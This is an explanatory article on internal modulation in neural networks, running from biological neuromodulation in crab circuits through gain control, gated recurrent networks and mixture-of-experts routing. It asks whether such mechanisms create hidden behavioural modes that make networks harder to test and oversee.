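# Do internal modulation mechanisms make neural networks harder to predict and oversee?

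## What internal modulation is

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, usually called neurons, that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. Training adjusts those strengths until the network does some task well, and in most networks they then stay fixed. In internal modulation, one part of the network changes how another part computes or learns, rather than only passing it data. The idea comes from the brain, where dopamine and serotonin do something similar, and versions of it now appear in systems ranging from small experimental agents to large language models. It matters for safety because a network whose parts adjust one another may behave differently in use than it did in testing.

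### From the brain to learning algorithms

Brains use chemical signals in two ways. In fast transmission, a neuron releases a transmitter within milliseconds of firing, and the transmitter passes the signal on by opening channels in the next cell. Neuromodulation is slower and more diffuse. *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* (Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali, 2025) reports that modulators such as dopamine and serotonin often spread through the fluid between cells, act for seconds, minutes or even hours, and set the state of a whole network. A modulator often cannot make a neuron fire by itself. *Neuromodulation and Individuality* (Maloney, 2021) explains that it changes how the neuron responds to ordinary transmitters. The two categories overlap, since one substance can do both jobs, and according to *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention* no exact definition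 of "neuromodulator" exists.

Much of what biologists know about modulated circuits comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 26 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that more than 30 substances modulate it. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* notes that a circuit of this kind can respond differently to the same influence under different modulatory conditions. In *Understanding Brains* (2015), the neuroscientist Eve Marder argues that a wiring diagram is indispensable but only a starting point. In her example, a computer model of five neurons, three entirely different mechanisms can produce almost the same change in output. Altering the strengths of the model's connections also produces a wide variety of behaviours, so knowing every connection in the circuit is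 not enough to predict what it will do.

That crustacean work supplied the founding insights of the field, according to *Neuromodulatory systems*; the term itself covered observations that did not fit the classical picture of transmitters acting only at the synapse. Computer scientists were meanwhile building related devices. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1992 that one network could produce changes in the weights (connection strengths) of another, and in 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published a memory cell with learned gates, the LSTM. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed a direct link between the chemistry and the algorithms. His subject was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a program has settings that an engineer normally tunes by hand, and Doya suggested that the brain tunes its own by means of neuromodulators. As the course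 text *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning* from OIST, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, summarises the proposal:

- Dopamine carries the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward that came and the reward the learner expected.
- Serotonin sets the discount factor, which fixes how much a distant reward counts. At a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value; at 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent.
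- Noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature. When this is high the learner nearly always takes the action that looks best, and when it is low the learner tries things almost at random.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, and with it the speed at which new experience displaces old.

The proposal has held up in part. OIST cites several laboratories that made rodents more willing to wait for a reward by activating serotonin neurons with light. It also cites work that ties the same neurons to flexible switching between choices and to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. In humans, Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues pooled 107 placebo-controlled drug studies in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (2025). Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of rewards by 0.35 standard deviations, which fits Doya's proposal,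 though the confidence interval only just excludes zero (0.02 to 0.67). Raising dopamine improved learning from reward, which also fits, but it slightly reduced discounting too, and serotonin affected learning from punishment. Matching one chemical to each setting is therefore too simple. For engineers, the lasting idea is probably the more general one that a few broadcast signals could adjust how a whole network learns and acts.

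### One network that tunes another

Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, carried the biological division of labour over into software. Their design has two networks. The main network reads the current situation and chooses an action. The neuromodulatory network reads the context (the earlier situations, the actions taken and the rewards that followed) and turns it into a short list of numbers, z. Every neuron in the main network receives the same z. An ordinary neuron adds up its inputs to get a total x and outputs σ(x), where σ is some fixed curve. The modulated neuron computes

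σ( (z·w_s) x + z·w_b )

where w_s and w_b are two lists of numbers that the neuron acquired in training. The product z·w_s stretches, flattens or reverses the neuron's response to its input, and z·w_b shifts it.

The researchers tested this on simulated agents that met a new variant of a task in every episode and had to work out which variant it was. On average, the two-network agents learned faster than conventional recurrent networks of nearly the same size, which feed their previous state back into themselves. On the simplest task, a recurrent network without hidden layers did equally well, so some of the advantage depends on the architecture. On that task, z hardly depended on the variant during the first few steps, then settled on values specific to the variant as rewards came in. From one variant to another, z changed the slopes of some neurons from positive to negative and made the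 slopes of others flat, which takes those neurons out of the computation.

In the hardest task, the agent saw two targets, one that added 100 points and one that subtracted 50, and had to discover which was which. After it had adapted, Vecoven and colleagues locked z at its current value. The agent kept heading for the right target, though it became slightly worse at avoiding the wrong one. When they swapped the rewards and kept z locked, the agent always moved towards the wrong target. When they unlocked z, it corrected itself. The connection strengths stayed the same throughout, so the switch between targets came entirely from z, a handful of numbers that the main network received from outside itself.

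### The general form

Nearly all the designs that count as modulation fit one pair of equations:

y(t) = f( x(t), m(t) )

m(t) = g( x(t), m(t − 1), feedback )

At time t the network receives an input x and gives an output y. The modulatory signal m is the number or set of numbers that alters how f turns x into y. The modulator is the part of the network that computes g, and "feedback" stands for rewards, errors and the results of earlier actions. A mode is a range of values of m, or of some stored state, within which the network behaves in one characteristic way. The agent with two targets has a mode for each target and an exploratory mode that it starts in. A hidden mode is one that occurs in use but that testers either did not reach or did not recognise beforehand. If testers had run that agent only in episodes where the left-hand target gave the reward, its mode for the other target would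 have been hidden.

The signal m is also an input, but an ordinary input adds to a neuron's total, whereas a modulatory signal typically multiplies, which changes how much every other input counts. The difference is one of degree, in machines as in biology. Most neurons in the Vecoven design have a maximum and a minimum output, and a large enough additive shift holds a neuron at one of them, where it stops responding to other inputs.

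Designs differ mainly in what m acts on. It can act on activity, as above. It can determine which subnetwork runs, as the router does in mixture-of-experts language models. It can also set how much the network learns from an experience, which is the role closest to Doya's proposal. *Position Paper* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026) treats several of these as instances of a single pattern, a base network plus a modulator network. The modulator's output might be a gain for each layer, a multiplier on the learning rate, or a gate that controls which connections can change.

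Memory is another target, and the LSTM is the standard example. The cell keeps a list of stored values and updates each of them at every step by a rule that *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) gives in compact form:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

The candidate is the new content that the cell could store. Both gates are numbers between 0 and 1, which the cell computes from the current input and its own previous output. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 leaves about 37 per cent of a stored value after a hundred steps, while one that stays at 0.9 leaves almost nothing. Researchers disagree about whether such gates count as neuromodulation. Li and colleagues think the resemblance is weak, because training alone fixes how the gates behave, with no separate modulatory stimulus, while gating in the brain responds to systems that work on several timescales. But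 *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes a neuromodulated cell that was designed from biology and turned out very similar to a GRU, a standard relative of the LSTM. For prediction and testing, what a gate does matters more than where the idea came from. By that standard a gate qualifies, because one set of weights computes a number that controls what happens to another signal.

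The signal can also act on the connection strengths, or weights, themselves. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the term "hypernetwork" for a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. In one test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork produced a layer of 12,544 weights from only four numbers, and accuracy was 99.24 per cent, against 99.28 for the ordinary method. The four numbers stay fixed after training, so this static version does not modulate the main network during use. The dynamic version does, through a small recurrent network that reads the current input and the main network's previous state at every time step and issues new weights. Generating all the weights took too much memory, so the hypernetwork instead rescales each row of a fixed weight matrix, which makes the method similar to the gain control of the Vecoven design. Some recent language models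 rewrite part of their own weights as a form of memory while they run.

### Where the signal comes from

For testing, the origin of m matters more than its target. There are three possibilities, and real systems often mix them.

The modulator may compute m afresh from the current input. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer of this sort. One set of weights turns the layer's input into the usual weighted sums. Two further sets turn the same input into numbers between −1 and 1, and the layer multiplies each sum by its number, so a neuron's signal can shrink, vanish or change sign. The network reconfigures itself in the sense that m changes with the input, but if m = g(x), then y = f(x, g(x)), which is a single fixed function of x. The same input therefore always gives the same output, apart from any randomness the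 designers add on purpose.

If m carries over from earlier steps, that guarantee no longer holds, and the same x can produce different outputs on different occasions because m(t − 1) differs. The Vecoven agent, the LSTM and the dynamic hypernetwork all work this way. NeuMoSync (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), a design for networks that learn one task after another, does so in part. Its controller reads the current input and a running average of each neuron's past activity, then sets four coefficients for every neuron.

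Someone can also set the modulation signal m from outside the network. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) describes a recurrent network in which an external context vector rescales the connections and shifts the neurons' excitability. When the vector is zero, the network behaves like an ordinary one. The modulation need not have been present during training. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) describes an already trained network that classified an image as a plane or a shark while the image gradually changed from the first to the second. Raising the gain of the network's neurons made it switch more easily from one classification to the other.

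The kind of modulating signal affects how hard a network is to test. If the signal is computed afresh for each input, testers can still miss bad behaviour that occurs only on particular inputs, but once they find such an input they can reproduce the behaviour at will. If the signal is set externally, they have to vary it as well as the inputs, which is feasible if they know about the signal and nobody later changes it to a value they didn't test. A signal that depends on earlier inputs is harder to test, because a good result for an input in one state is little evidence of how the network will handle the same input in another. Testers therefore have to test sequences of inputs, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Testers also tend to start each trial from a clean state, while a system in use may have been running for a long time.

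A network with a carried-over signal is still a fixed function, but it depends on its whole history and starting state instead of only its latest input, so a tester has more to cover. This is true of any recurrent network, modulated or not. With modulation, a small change in m may also have a large effect, because it can alter the response of every neuron at once.

### Four tasks and two questions

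Predicting a network means saying in advance what it will do with a given input in a given state. Evaluating it means running it on chosen cases and drawing a conclusion about untested ones. Interpreting it means finding out which internal parts and signals produce a behaviour, and overseeing it means watching it in use with the ability to step in. It is possible to do one of these without another. For example, Vecoven and colleagues could hold their agent in one mode by locking z, a crude kind of oversight, without fully knowing what z encoded.

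The evidence from biology is mixed on whether modulation creates hidden modes. Maloney points out that a change in the properties of neurons can make a circuit so sensitive that small differences have large effects on behaviour, or so insensitive that large differences hardly matter. In the crab, adding serotonin and another modulator widened the range of connection strengths that produced a regular rhythm, which made the circuit more robust and, presumably, easier to predict.

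The evidence on whether people can understand modulated networks is just as mixed, even within the Vecoven experiments. On the simplest task, z varied smoothly with the agent's task variant, so plotting a few numbers showed what the agent had inferred. On the task with two targets, some components of z varied with which target gave the reward, while others varied with the agent's own situation in ways the researchers found hard to interpret.

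## Signals that rescale a network's activity or connections

The simplest modulatory signals multiply either a neuron's total input, which changes the neuron's gain, or the strengths of the connections between neurons. Even in a network with one neuron, this rescaling can change what the network does, not just how strongly it does it, although the wiring stays the same.

### A single unit

Take a unit that feeds its own output back into itself:

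x(t + 1) = tanh( g · x(t) )

Tanh is an S-shaped curve. It is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 near zero, and it flattens towards −1 and +1 further out. The gain g is the modulatory signal, which somebody sets from outside in this example.

At g = 0.9, each step shrinks x by a tenth or more, so any starting value decays toward zero, with at most about half a per cent of it left after 50 steps. At g = 1.5, small values grow instead. A starting value of 0.01 becomes 0.015, then 0.0225, and after about fifteen steps settles near +0.86, where the flattening of the curve exactly cancels the gain. A starting value of −0.01 settles near −0.86. At this gain, the unit stores one bit, the sign of its starting value, as long as nothing disturbs it.

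Someone who tested the unit only at 0.9 would not find this memory, even after trying every possible starting value. They would conclude that activity always returns to zero, which is true for every gain up to 1. Above 1, activity can settle at either of two resting values, which move away from zero quickly as the gain rises and are already at about ±0.50 when g = 1.1.

The gain also changes how the unit responds to inputs. Suppose the unit receives an input u and computes tanh(g·x + u). At g = 0.9, the effect of any input fades once the input stops. At g = 1.5, a unit resting at +0.86 hardly moves under an input of −0.1, however long it lasts. An input of −0.3 lasting ten steps switches the unit to the negative resting state, where it stays after the input stops. The threshold is about −0.21. So even a tester who chose the right gain could miss one of the two resting states by always starting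 from the same side and using only weak inputs.

Raising the gain to 2 moves the borderline to about −0.53, which makes the stored bit harder to overturn. But in the plane-and-shark classifier from *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints*, a higher gain made switching easier, so the direction of the effect depends on the rest of the network. The same review describes a network of 50 randomly connected neurons with an output trained to recall an input from 30 steps earlier. Recall was impossible without connections and improved as the connections grew stronger, until the network was carrying more of its input history than 50 neurons can represent.

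### Several behaviours from one set of weights

In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues asked whether a single multiplying factor could switch a whole network between trained behaviours. Their networks had 200 neurons, 80 per cent of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory. They trained the networks on two versions of Go/No-Go, a standard laboratory test. In the ordinary version, the network must output +1 ("Go") after a pulse and 0 ("No-Go") if no pulse comes. In the second version, it must output 0 after a pulse and −1 if no pulse comes. The input does not indicate which version applies. The researchers signal the second version only by multiplying the strength of every connection between the neurons by the same number, for example 0.5.

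The task is impossible without that factor, because the same input would have to produce two different outputs. Ten separately trained networks learned both versions with it. Every factor above 1 that the researchers tried gave perfect scores. Factors below 1 also worked, unless they were so close to 1 that the two conditions hardly differed, or so small (one hundredth, say) that the neurons had almost no influence on one another.

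One number can do this much because each neuron adds up excitation and subtracts inhibition. If all the connections double in strength, the ratio between the two stays the same but the difference doubles, so a neuron that receives slightly more inhibition than excitation is now inhibited twice as strongly. That neuron then stops inhibiting others, which become more active. In one network that Tsuda and colleagues analyzed, amplifying the weights made one group of inhibitory neurons suppress another more strongly, which released a third group from inhibition. For the same stimulus, the activity of the whole population followed a different path at each of the two levels of the factor.

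Tsuda and colleagues distinguish this rescaling of connections from gain control. A neuron in their model can't fire at a rate above 1, however high its gain, whereas a doubled connection can deliver twice as much to the next neuron. The distinction matters less when every neuron gets the same factor. If x is a neuron's summed input and g is a gain common to all neurons, rewriting the equations in terms of y = g·x turns the gain into a factor that multiplies all the recurrent connections, the outside input and the noise.

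With two stimuli and three possible outputs, there are nine ways to assign a response to each stimulus, and the researchers tried to train one network to perform all nine. Scaling the whole network by a different factor for each behaviour worked for three behaviours in all five attempts, but never for four or more. When the researchers instead divided most of the network into nine groups, each a tenth of the neurons, and multiplied the connections of a different group by 2.5 for each behaviour, networks learned all nine. Larger, overlapping groups were less reliable.

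Targeting also makes testing harder. A factor applied to the whole network is one number, so a tester can easily vary it across its full range. Nine groups that can each be on or off allow 512 settings, and training specifies the right behaviour for only nine of them.

*Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller network, with about ten hidden neurons, that produced several behaviours. The researchers trained it by simulated evolution, which varies the best networks of each generation instead of calculating how each weight should change. The network had to perform five logic tasks (XOR, AND, OR, NAND and NOR), each of which turns two bits into one. For each task, the researchers supplied a signal of four numbers. Three set the gain, threshold and gate of every neuron, through sensitivities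 that evolved along with the weights. The fourth could flip the final output. NAND is AND with its output flipped, and NOR is OR with its output flipped, so the hidden neurons had to support only three different computations.

The researchers also changed the neurons' response curve from task to task, using a sine wave for XOR and tanh for the rest. In all 30 runs, evolution found one set of weights that solved all five tasks, after a median of 14 generations. When every task received the same signal, no run succeeded. With task-specific signals but tanh for every task, all 54 runs failed because evolution got stuck on XOR with three of the four input patterns right. The correct answer for XOR goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the number of ones in the input rises, and a single neuron whose response only rises can't produce that pattern.

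Gains and thresholds can support this mix of tasks without a change of curve. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, found suitable weights for the same architecture with tanh alone in every run at its better setting. Evolution also succeeded in every run when all five tasks used the sine. The obstacle was therefore in the search, and a modulated network may be capable of behaviours that one search method fails to find.

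In a more reassuring experiment, Claret and colleagues took networks that had learned only the other four tasks with tanh, switched them from tanh to a sine, and tested them on XOR. They scored 50 per cent, which is chance, so the new setting did not by itself give them a skill they had never been trained in. A hidden mode can still be harmful without being skilful, but this is some evidence against the idea that unused settings contain many fully formed abilities.

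These networks are about as easy to test as a system with several modes can be. There are five signals and four input patterns, so 20 trials cover everything the network is meant to do. Those trials are enough only because the experimenters choose the signal and tell the network which task it faces. If a system had to work out the task for itself, a wrong guess could trigger the wrong behaviour, and the 20 trials would not show how often that happens.

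### Between the trained levels

A factor trained at two values can usually also take values between them. To test these intermediate values, Tsuda and colleagues trained 29 networks separately on the two versions of Go/No-Go, with a factor of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. They then ran each network at factors between 1 and 9 and recorded its output halfway through a trial with a pulse. The correct output is +1 at a factor of 1 and 0 at a factor of 9.

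In every network the output moved from one value to the other along a curve that a simple formula could describe, but the position and steepness of the curve differed greatly between networks. The halfway point, at which the output had fallen to 0.5, ranged from 2.1 to 6.5. At a factor of 4, one network could therefore have mostly switched to No-Go while another still mostly produced Go, although the two were indistinguishable at the levels used in training. The steepness ranged from 0.9 to 26.3. If that figure is the coefficient in the usual S-shaped formula, the output of the most gradual network fell from 90 to 10 per cent of its original value over a change of almost five in the factor, while that of the steepest network did so over less than 0.2.

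The change was smooth in that intermediate factors produced intermediate activity and outputs, with no unrelated third behaviour. Anyone able to set the factor could find the transition by trying a series of values. But the researchers used nine levels, spaced one apart, so the steepest networks must have switched almost completely between two neighbouring levels. It is hard to tell from such a series exactly how steep those networks were, and they would look like switches to a tester using a coarser one.

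A tester could only partly predict the halfway point without running the whole series. Networks with a longer tail of strong excitatory connections tended to need a larger factor, with a correlation of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A single extra measurement gave a better prediction. Tsuda and colleagues raised the factor slightly and compared the direction in which a network's activity first moved with the direction of its final destination. Networks with a wider angle between the two directions tended to switch later, with a correlation of 0.60.

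That angle matters because the activity does not move in a straight line between the two conditions. When the researchers artificially blended the two end states in equal steps along a straight line, all the networks had nearly the same halfway point. Training had fixed only the ends of each path, and most of the differences between networks came from the curved paths their activity actually took.

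### Hidden differences in the crab

Biologists knew this problem from the crab's stomach circuit. Part of that circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. Eve Marder told the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018) that many of the properties that shape the rhythm vary two- to sixfold between crabs. The rhythms themselves are much alike but not identical. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that in undisturbed recordings from 346 crabs, each measure of the rhythm varied more between animals than within one.

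Temperature can reveal the underlying differences. Current enters and leaves a neuron through pores called ion channels, and warming changes how much current each channel carries and how fast it opens. Temperature is not strictly a modulator, but it rescales the whole circuit at once. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to cut off the main input to the three neurons that set the pace of the rhythm. They then warmed 14 of these three-neuron pacemakers, each from a different crab, from 11 to 31°C.

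From 11 to 19°C the rhythms sped up, and the spread between animals did not change significantly. Above 19°C, the animals diverged. By the end, seven pacemakers had stopped, four had levelled off or slowed down, and three had kept speeding up throughout. In some of those that stopped, the oscillations shrank gradually, while others went from full strength to silence at once. One, held at a steady 35°C, switched back and forth between a full rhythm and none, so near its limit the temperature alone no longer determined what it did.

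To explain the crashes, Rinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a single oscillating neuron. When warming multiplied all the model's conductances and rates by the same factor, the rhythm got faster but kept its shape, and it didn't stop at any temperature. When the channels' opening sped up more than their conductance increased, which is closer to what biologists measure, the model fell silent above a critical temperature. Versions of the model that behaved almost identically at 11°C behaved very differently when warmed, and their exact settings at 11°C determined how they crashed.

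This is consistent with the Go/No-Go networks, where one common factor was enough to change the behaviour completely, because the factor was applied to different things in the two cases. In the crab model, it multiplies every term in the equations, so the same activity unfolds faster. Tsuda and colleagues multiplied the connections between neurons but not the natural decay of each neuron's activity or the strength of the outside input. That changes the balance among the three, which produces new behaviour.

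Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied the same phenomenon in a much larger population of 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and so fire in turn. All the circuits had nearly the same timing but different underlying properties. The researchers strengthened or weakened each type of ion channel step by step and measured how far the timing drifted. Some circuits barely changed and others lost their rhythm. Certain combinations of channel strengths predicted how a circuit would respond, even when its other properties were unknown. Disturbing a circuit can therefore reveal internal differences that observing it under normal conditions does not.

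Crab circuits are still robust to temperature changes. In the species that Rinberg and colleagues used, the whole circuit keeps the relative timing of its neurons stable from 7 to 23°C. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) add in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* that the temperature at which the rhythm breaks down may depend on the animal's environment. In *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, two crustacean species kept a regular rhythm over a span of around 30 degrees and lost it only at the hot and cold extremes. A circuit that has stopped starts again when it returns to a tolerable temperature.

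The crabs' natural habitat ranges from about 8 to 24°C, almost exactly the range in which the rhythm is stable. Natural selection had, in effect, tested these circuits only within that range. A trained network probably also behaves reliably under the conditions covered by its training or testing, with hidden differences appearing under other conditions.

Modulators often seem to help keep the circuit stable. *Mapping circuit dynamics* reports that cutting the nerve that brings modulators to the circuit can make a regular rhythm irregular. This fits the earlier finding that serotonin and a second modulator widened the range of connection strengths that produced a rhythm. Maloney found much less experimental evidence that modulators amplify differences between individuals, although simplified models predict that they can. It is unclear whether evolution favours stabilising modulators or researchers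 have looked for them more.

### When the network sets its own gates

So far, someone outside the network has chosen the factor. In the gated networks that engineers use for speech and text, each neuron's gates depend on the activity of the other neurons, which in turn depends on the gates. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, worked out what such a loop can do. In a slightly simplified form, each neuron in their model has an internal state h that changes according to

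rate of change of h = update gate × ( −h + recurrent input ) + outside input

The recurrent input is a weighted sum over the other neurons, each contributing tanh(g·h) multiplied by its own output gate. If both gates are fully open, the model reduces to an ordinary recurrent network. Each type of gate also has a sensitivity. At low sensitivity the gates stay about half open whatever the network does, and at high sensitivity they act like switches.

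The update gate controls timescales by multiplying both the decay and the recurrent input. It works like the common factor in the crab model, except that each neuron has its own timescale. A neuron whose gate is nearly closed hardly changes. When the gates act like switches, many neurons freeze at once and the network can hold a trace of an input long after the input ends. Earlier models needed precisely tuned connections to do this, but gated networks can do it over a broad range of gains, roughly from 2 to 6.2 when the output gates stay half open. Memories last indefinitely only in the ideal case of perfectly sharp switches, but real gates come close. A short input to the update gates can also clear the memory by scrambling the stored state.

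The output gate controls the dimensionality of the network's activity, meaning the number of independent directions it can take. It can also produce an abrupt jump into chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially until long-range prediction becomes impossible. In the single unit, the resting state at zero became unstable at a gain of 1. In the gated network this happens at a gain of 2, because a half-open output gate halves each neuron's contribution. Below 2, small disturbances die out, which can make the network look safe even when it is capable of chaos. If the gain is between about 1.63 and 2 and the output gates are sensitive enough, chaotic activity exists alongside the stable resting state, and the starting point determines which one occurs.

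Near this boundary, a constant input can push a quiet network into strong chaos, even though inputs to ordinary random networks tend to calm them. As the output gates become more sensitive, the network first acquires unstable balance points, whose number grows exponentially with the network's size. The only outward sign is that disturbances take slightly longer to settle. Then, at a second threshold, the rate at which small differences grow jumps from negative to positive. A tester who only watched the undisturbed network would see it at rest on both sides of this threshold.

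The theory rests on strong assumptions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues draw all the connections at random from a bell curve and assume a very large number of neurons. Their main results leave out biases, the constant offsets that most real networks have. The calculation of the jump is exact only if the update gates do not respond to activity, though the researchers argue that it should also hold when they respond moderately. In a finite network, the chaos that coexists with a stable resting state eventually dies out, but it lasts longer in networks with more neurons. Training also makes the connections non-random, so the theory describes a network before it has learned anything. It shows what self-adjusting gates can do, but not how often trained gates do it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conjecture that the GRU, a common gated design, has the same kind of jump.

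### When rescaling is predictable

A network's behavior at two levels of a signal can be a poor guide to its behavior at a level in between. Tsuda and colleagues trained networks on data from fruit flies, which respond to weaker sugar solutions the hungrier they are. The networks learned to imitate well-fed flies at a scaling factor of 1 and flies after two days without food at a factor of 5. At an untrained factor of 3, their average response closely matched that of flies after one day without food, but individual networks varied widely. Offered the same sugar solution at that factor, 30 networks gave response probabilities from 0.10 to 0.66. This variation matters because someone who deploys a system usually has only one network.

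When the researchers raised the factor above the highest trained value, some Go/No-Go networks behaved as before, but others produced outputs that were wrong for both versions of the task. The networks' performance at the trained levels did not distinguish the two groups.

Tsuda and colleagues also tried an additive signal, a constant current into the neurons they had been modulating. Like the multiplying factor, the current could push a network from one behaviour towards the other, and the amount needed again varied widely. Across 30 networks, though, how easily the current shifted a network did not correlate significantly with how easily the factor did. A network that resists one intervention may therefore be sensitive to another.

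The modulated networks were more dependable under noise than networks that learned which version of the task applied from a brief extra input at the start of the trial. Their errors rose more slowly as noise in the inputs increased, because the modulating factor stays in place throughout the trial and can't get lost in the noise. An extra input that lasted for the whole trial gave much the same protection, so the advantage comes at least partly from how long the signal lasts.

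When testers can set the signal themselves, rescaling is most predictable within the range they tested and where the output changes slowly compared with the spacing of their tests. Each setting must also produce the same behaviour regardless of what came before. The single unit does not meet this condition at g = 1.5, so a tester who sweeps the gain but always starts from a positive value finds only half of the unit's possible behaviour.

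The same unit can also set its own gain. Suppose the gain g is 0.9 plus a running average of the size of recent inputs. With weak inputs, the gain stays below 1 and the unit loses any trace of earlier inputs. A run of strong inputs lifts the gain above 1, and while it stays there, the unit retains a sign, positive or negative, that it would otherwise have lost. This happens without anyone changing a setting, and a test that used only weak inputs would never reveal the memory, however long it ran.

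## Routers that choose which part of a network runs

In mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models, the modulatory signal determines which parts of the network run. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary ("dense") model passes every token through all of its weights. An MoE model contains sets of parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more weights than it uses for each token.

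According to *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026), most leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now use this design. Mixtral 8x7B, an early example, has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 of them per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, and Willison (2026) reports that somebody ran it on a computer with 48 gigabytes of memory.

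### One layer, step by step

An MoE layer receives a list of numbers, x, that represents a token in its context. It then does the following:

1. The router gives each expert i a score, z_i = w_i · x + b_i, where w_i and b_i are numbers that the router acquired in training.
2. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. A softmax turns the kept scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Expert i gets exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the kept experts.
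4. The kept experts each process x, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, which changes the weights but not which experts are selected. The layer adds its output to the token's running representation, and the next MoE layer repeats the procedure with its own router and experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B does this 48 times per token.

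Left alone, routers tend to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training while the others learn little. Designers usually counter this with a penalty during training. In the standard version, as Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give it, the penalty is

α · N · Σ f_e · P_e

where N is the number of experts, f_e is the fraction of inputs that go to expert e, P_e is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With eight experts in equal use, the penalty is α. If everything goes to one expert, it is 8α.

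The modulatory signal m consists of the chosen experts and their weights, and the router computes it separately for each token. The token's representation carries information about the earlier text, so the whole prompt can influence the choice. In exact arithmetic, nothing outside the prompt would influence it, so any bad response would be reproducible. But computers round numbers, and routing is unusually sensitive to rounding.

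### How large the jump is

Suppose a layer has three experts with scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00 and runs only the top two. A softmax over all three scores gives them 57.5, 21.4 and 21.1 per cent of the weight. If the third score rises by 0.02, the third expert replaces the second, which had about 21 per cent of the weight, or 27.1 per cent if the layer divides the weight between the two chosen experts only. If the second score rises by 0.02 instead, the same two experts run, and the second expert's share of their combined weight rises only from 27.1 to 27.5 per cent.

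The output changes by about 0.27 times the difference between the two experts' outputs, so the swap has little effect if they do much the same thing with this token. A swap also has less effect in models that use more experts at once. The expert replaced is always the lowest-ranked of those chosen, and in a model that uses eight, its share of their combined weight can't exceed an eighth.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) measured this in a small agent that plays a card game by mixing two experts. The experts preferred different moves in roughly 6 to 17 per cent of positions, depending on the version of the agent. But the agent would have made the same move more than 97 per cent of the time using only its top-ranked expert. This figure is only suggestive, because the agent played against a random opponent and because a language model has many layers in which small changes can add up.

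*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the possible values of x divide into regions, each with its own set of chosen experts. Within a region the output changes smoothly, but it jumps at the borders, where the last chosen expert ties with the best one left out. The borders have no volume, but a token can easily lie near one. The share of the space within a small distance ε of a two-way tie shrinks in proportion to ε, and for a three-way tie in proportion to ε², so when a small disturbance changes the set of chosen experts, it nearly always swaps just one.

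Tran Huu and colleagues also proved that a token under steadily accumulating random noise eventually crosses a border, and that once the noise's standard deviation equals the distance to the nearest border, there is at least a 32 per cent chance that the set of experts has changed at some point. They removed the jumps by blending in the runner-up experts near each border. This added little computation and improved performance on language and vision tasks, so the discontinuity is a design choice that engineers could reverse.

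Noise experiments on real routers are harder to interpret. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports that the choice of experts became much less stable when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the typical length of a token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it). If the researchers added this noise to each number separately, the total disturbance would not be small. For a token with 2,000 numbers, it would be about 22 per cent of the vector's length.

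### Rounding, with and without a router

The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the result. If each step is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Chips keep more digits, but the last one still depends on the order, which varies with the software and hardware. This usually shifts a dense model's output slightly, but in an MoE model it can also change which expert the router picks when two have nearly equal scores.

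Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses an inference engine to write answers quickly and a separate training engine to recompute the probability of every token and adjust the weights. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, then ran the same text through the training engine with the same model weights. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences had fallen at random across the model's 48 layers, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have been affected, so some tokens probably have much more stable routes than others.

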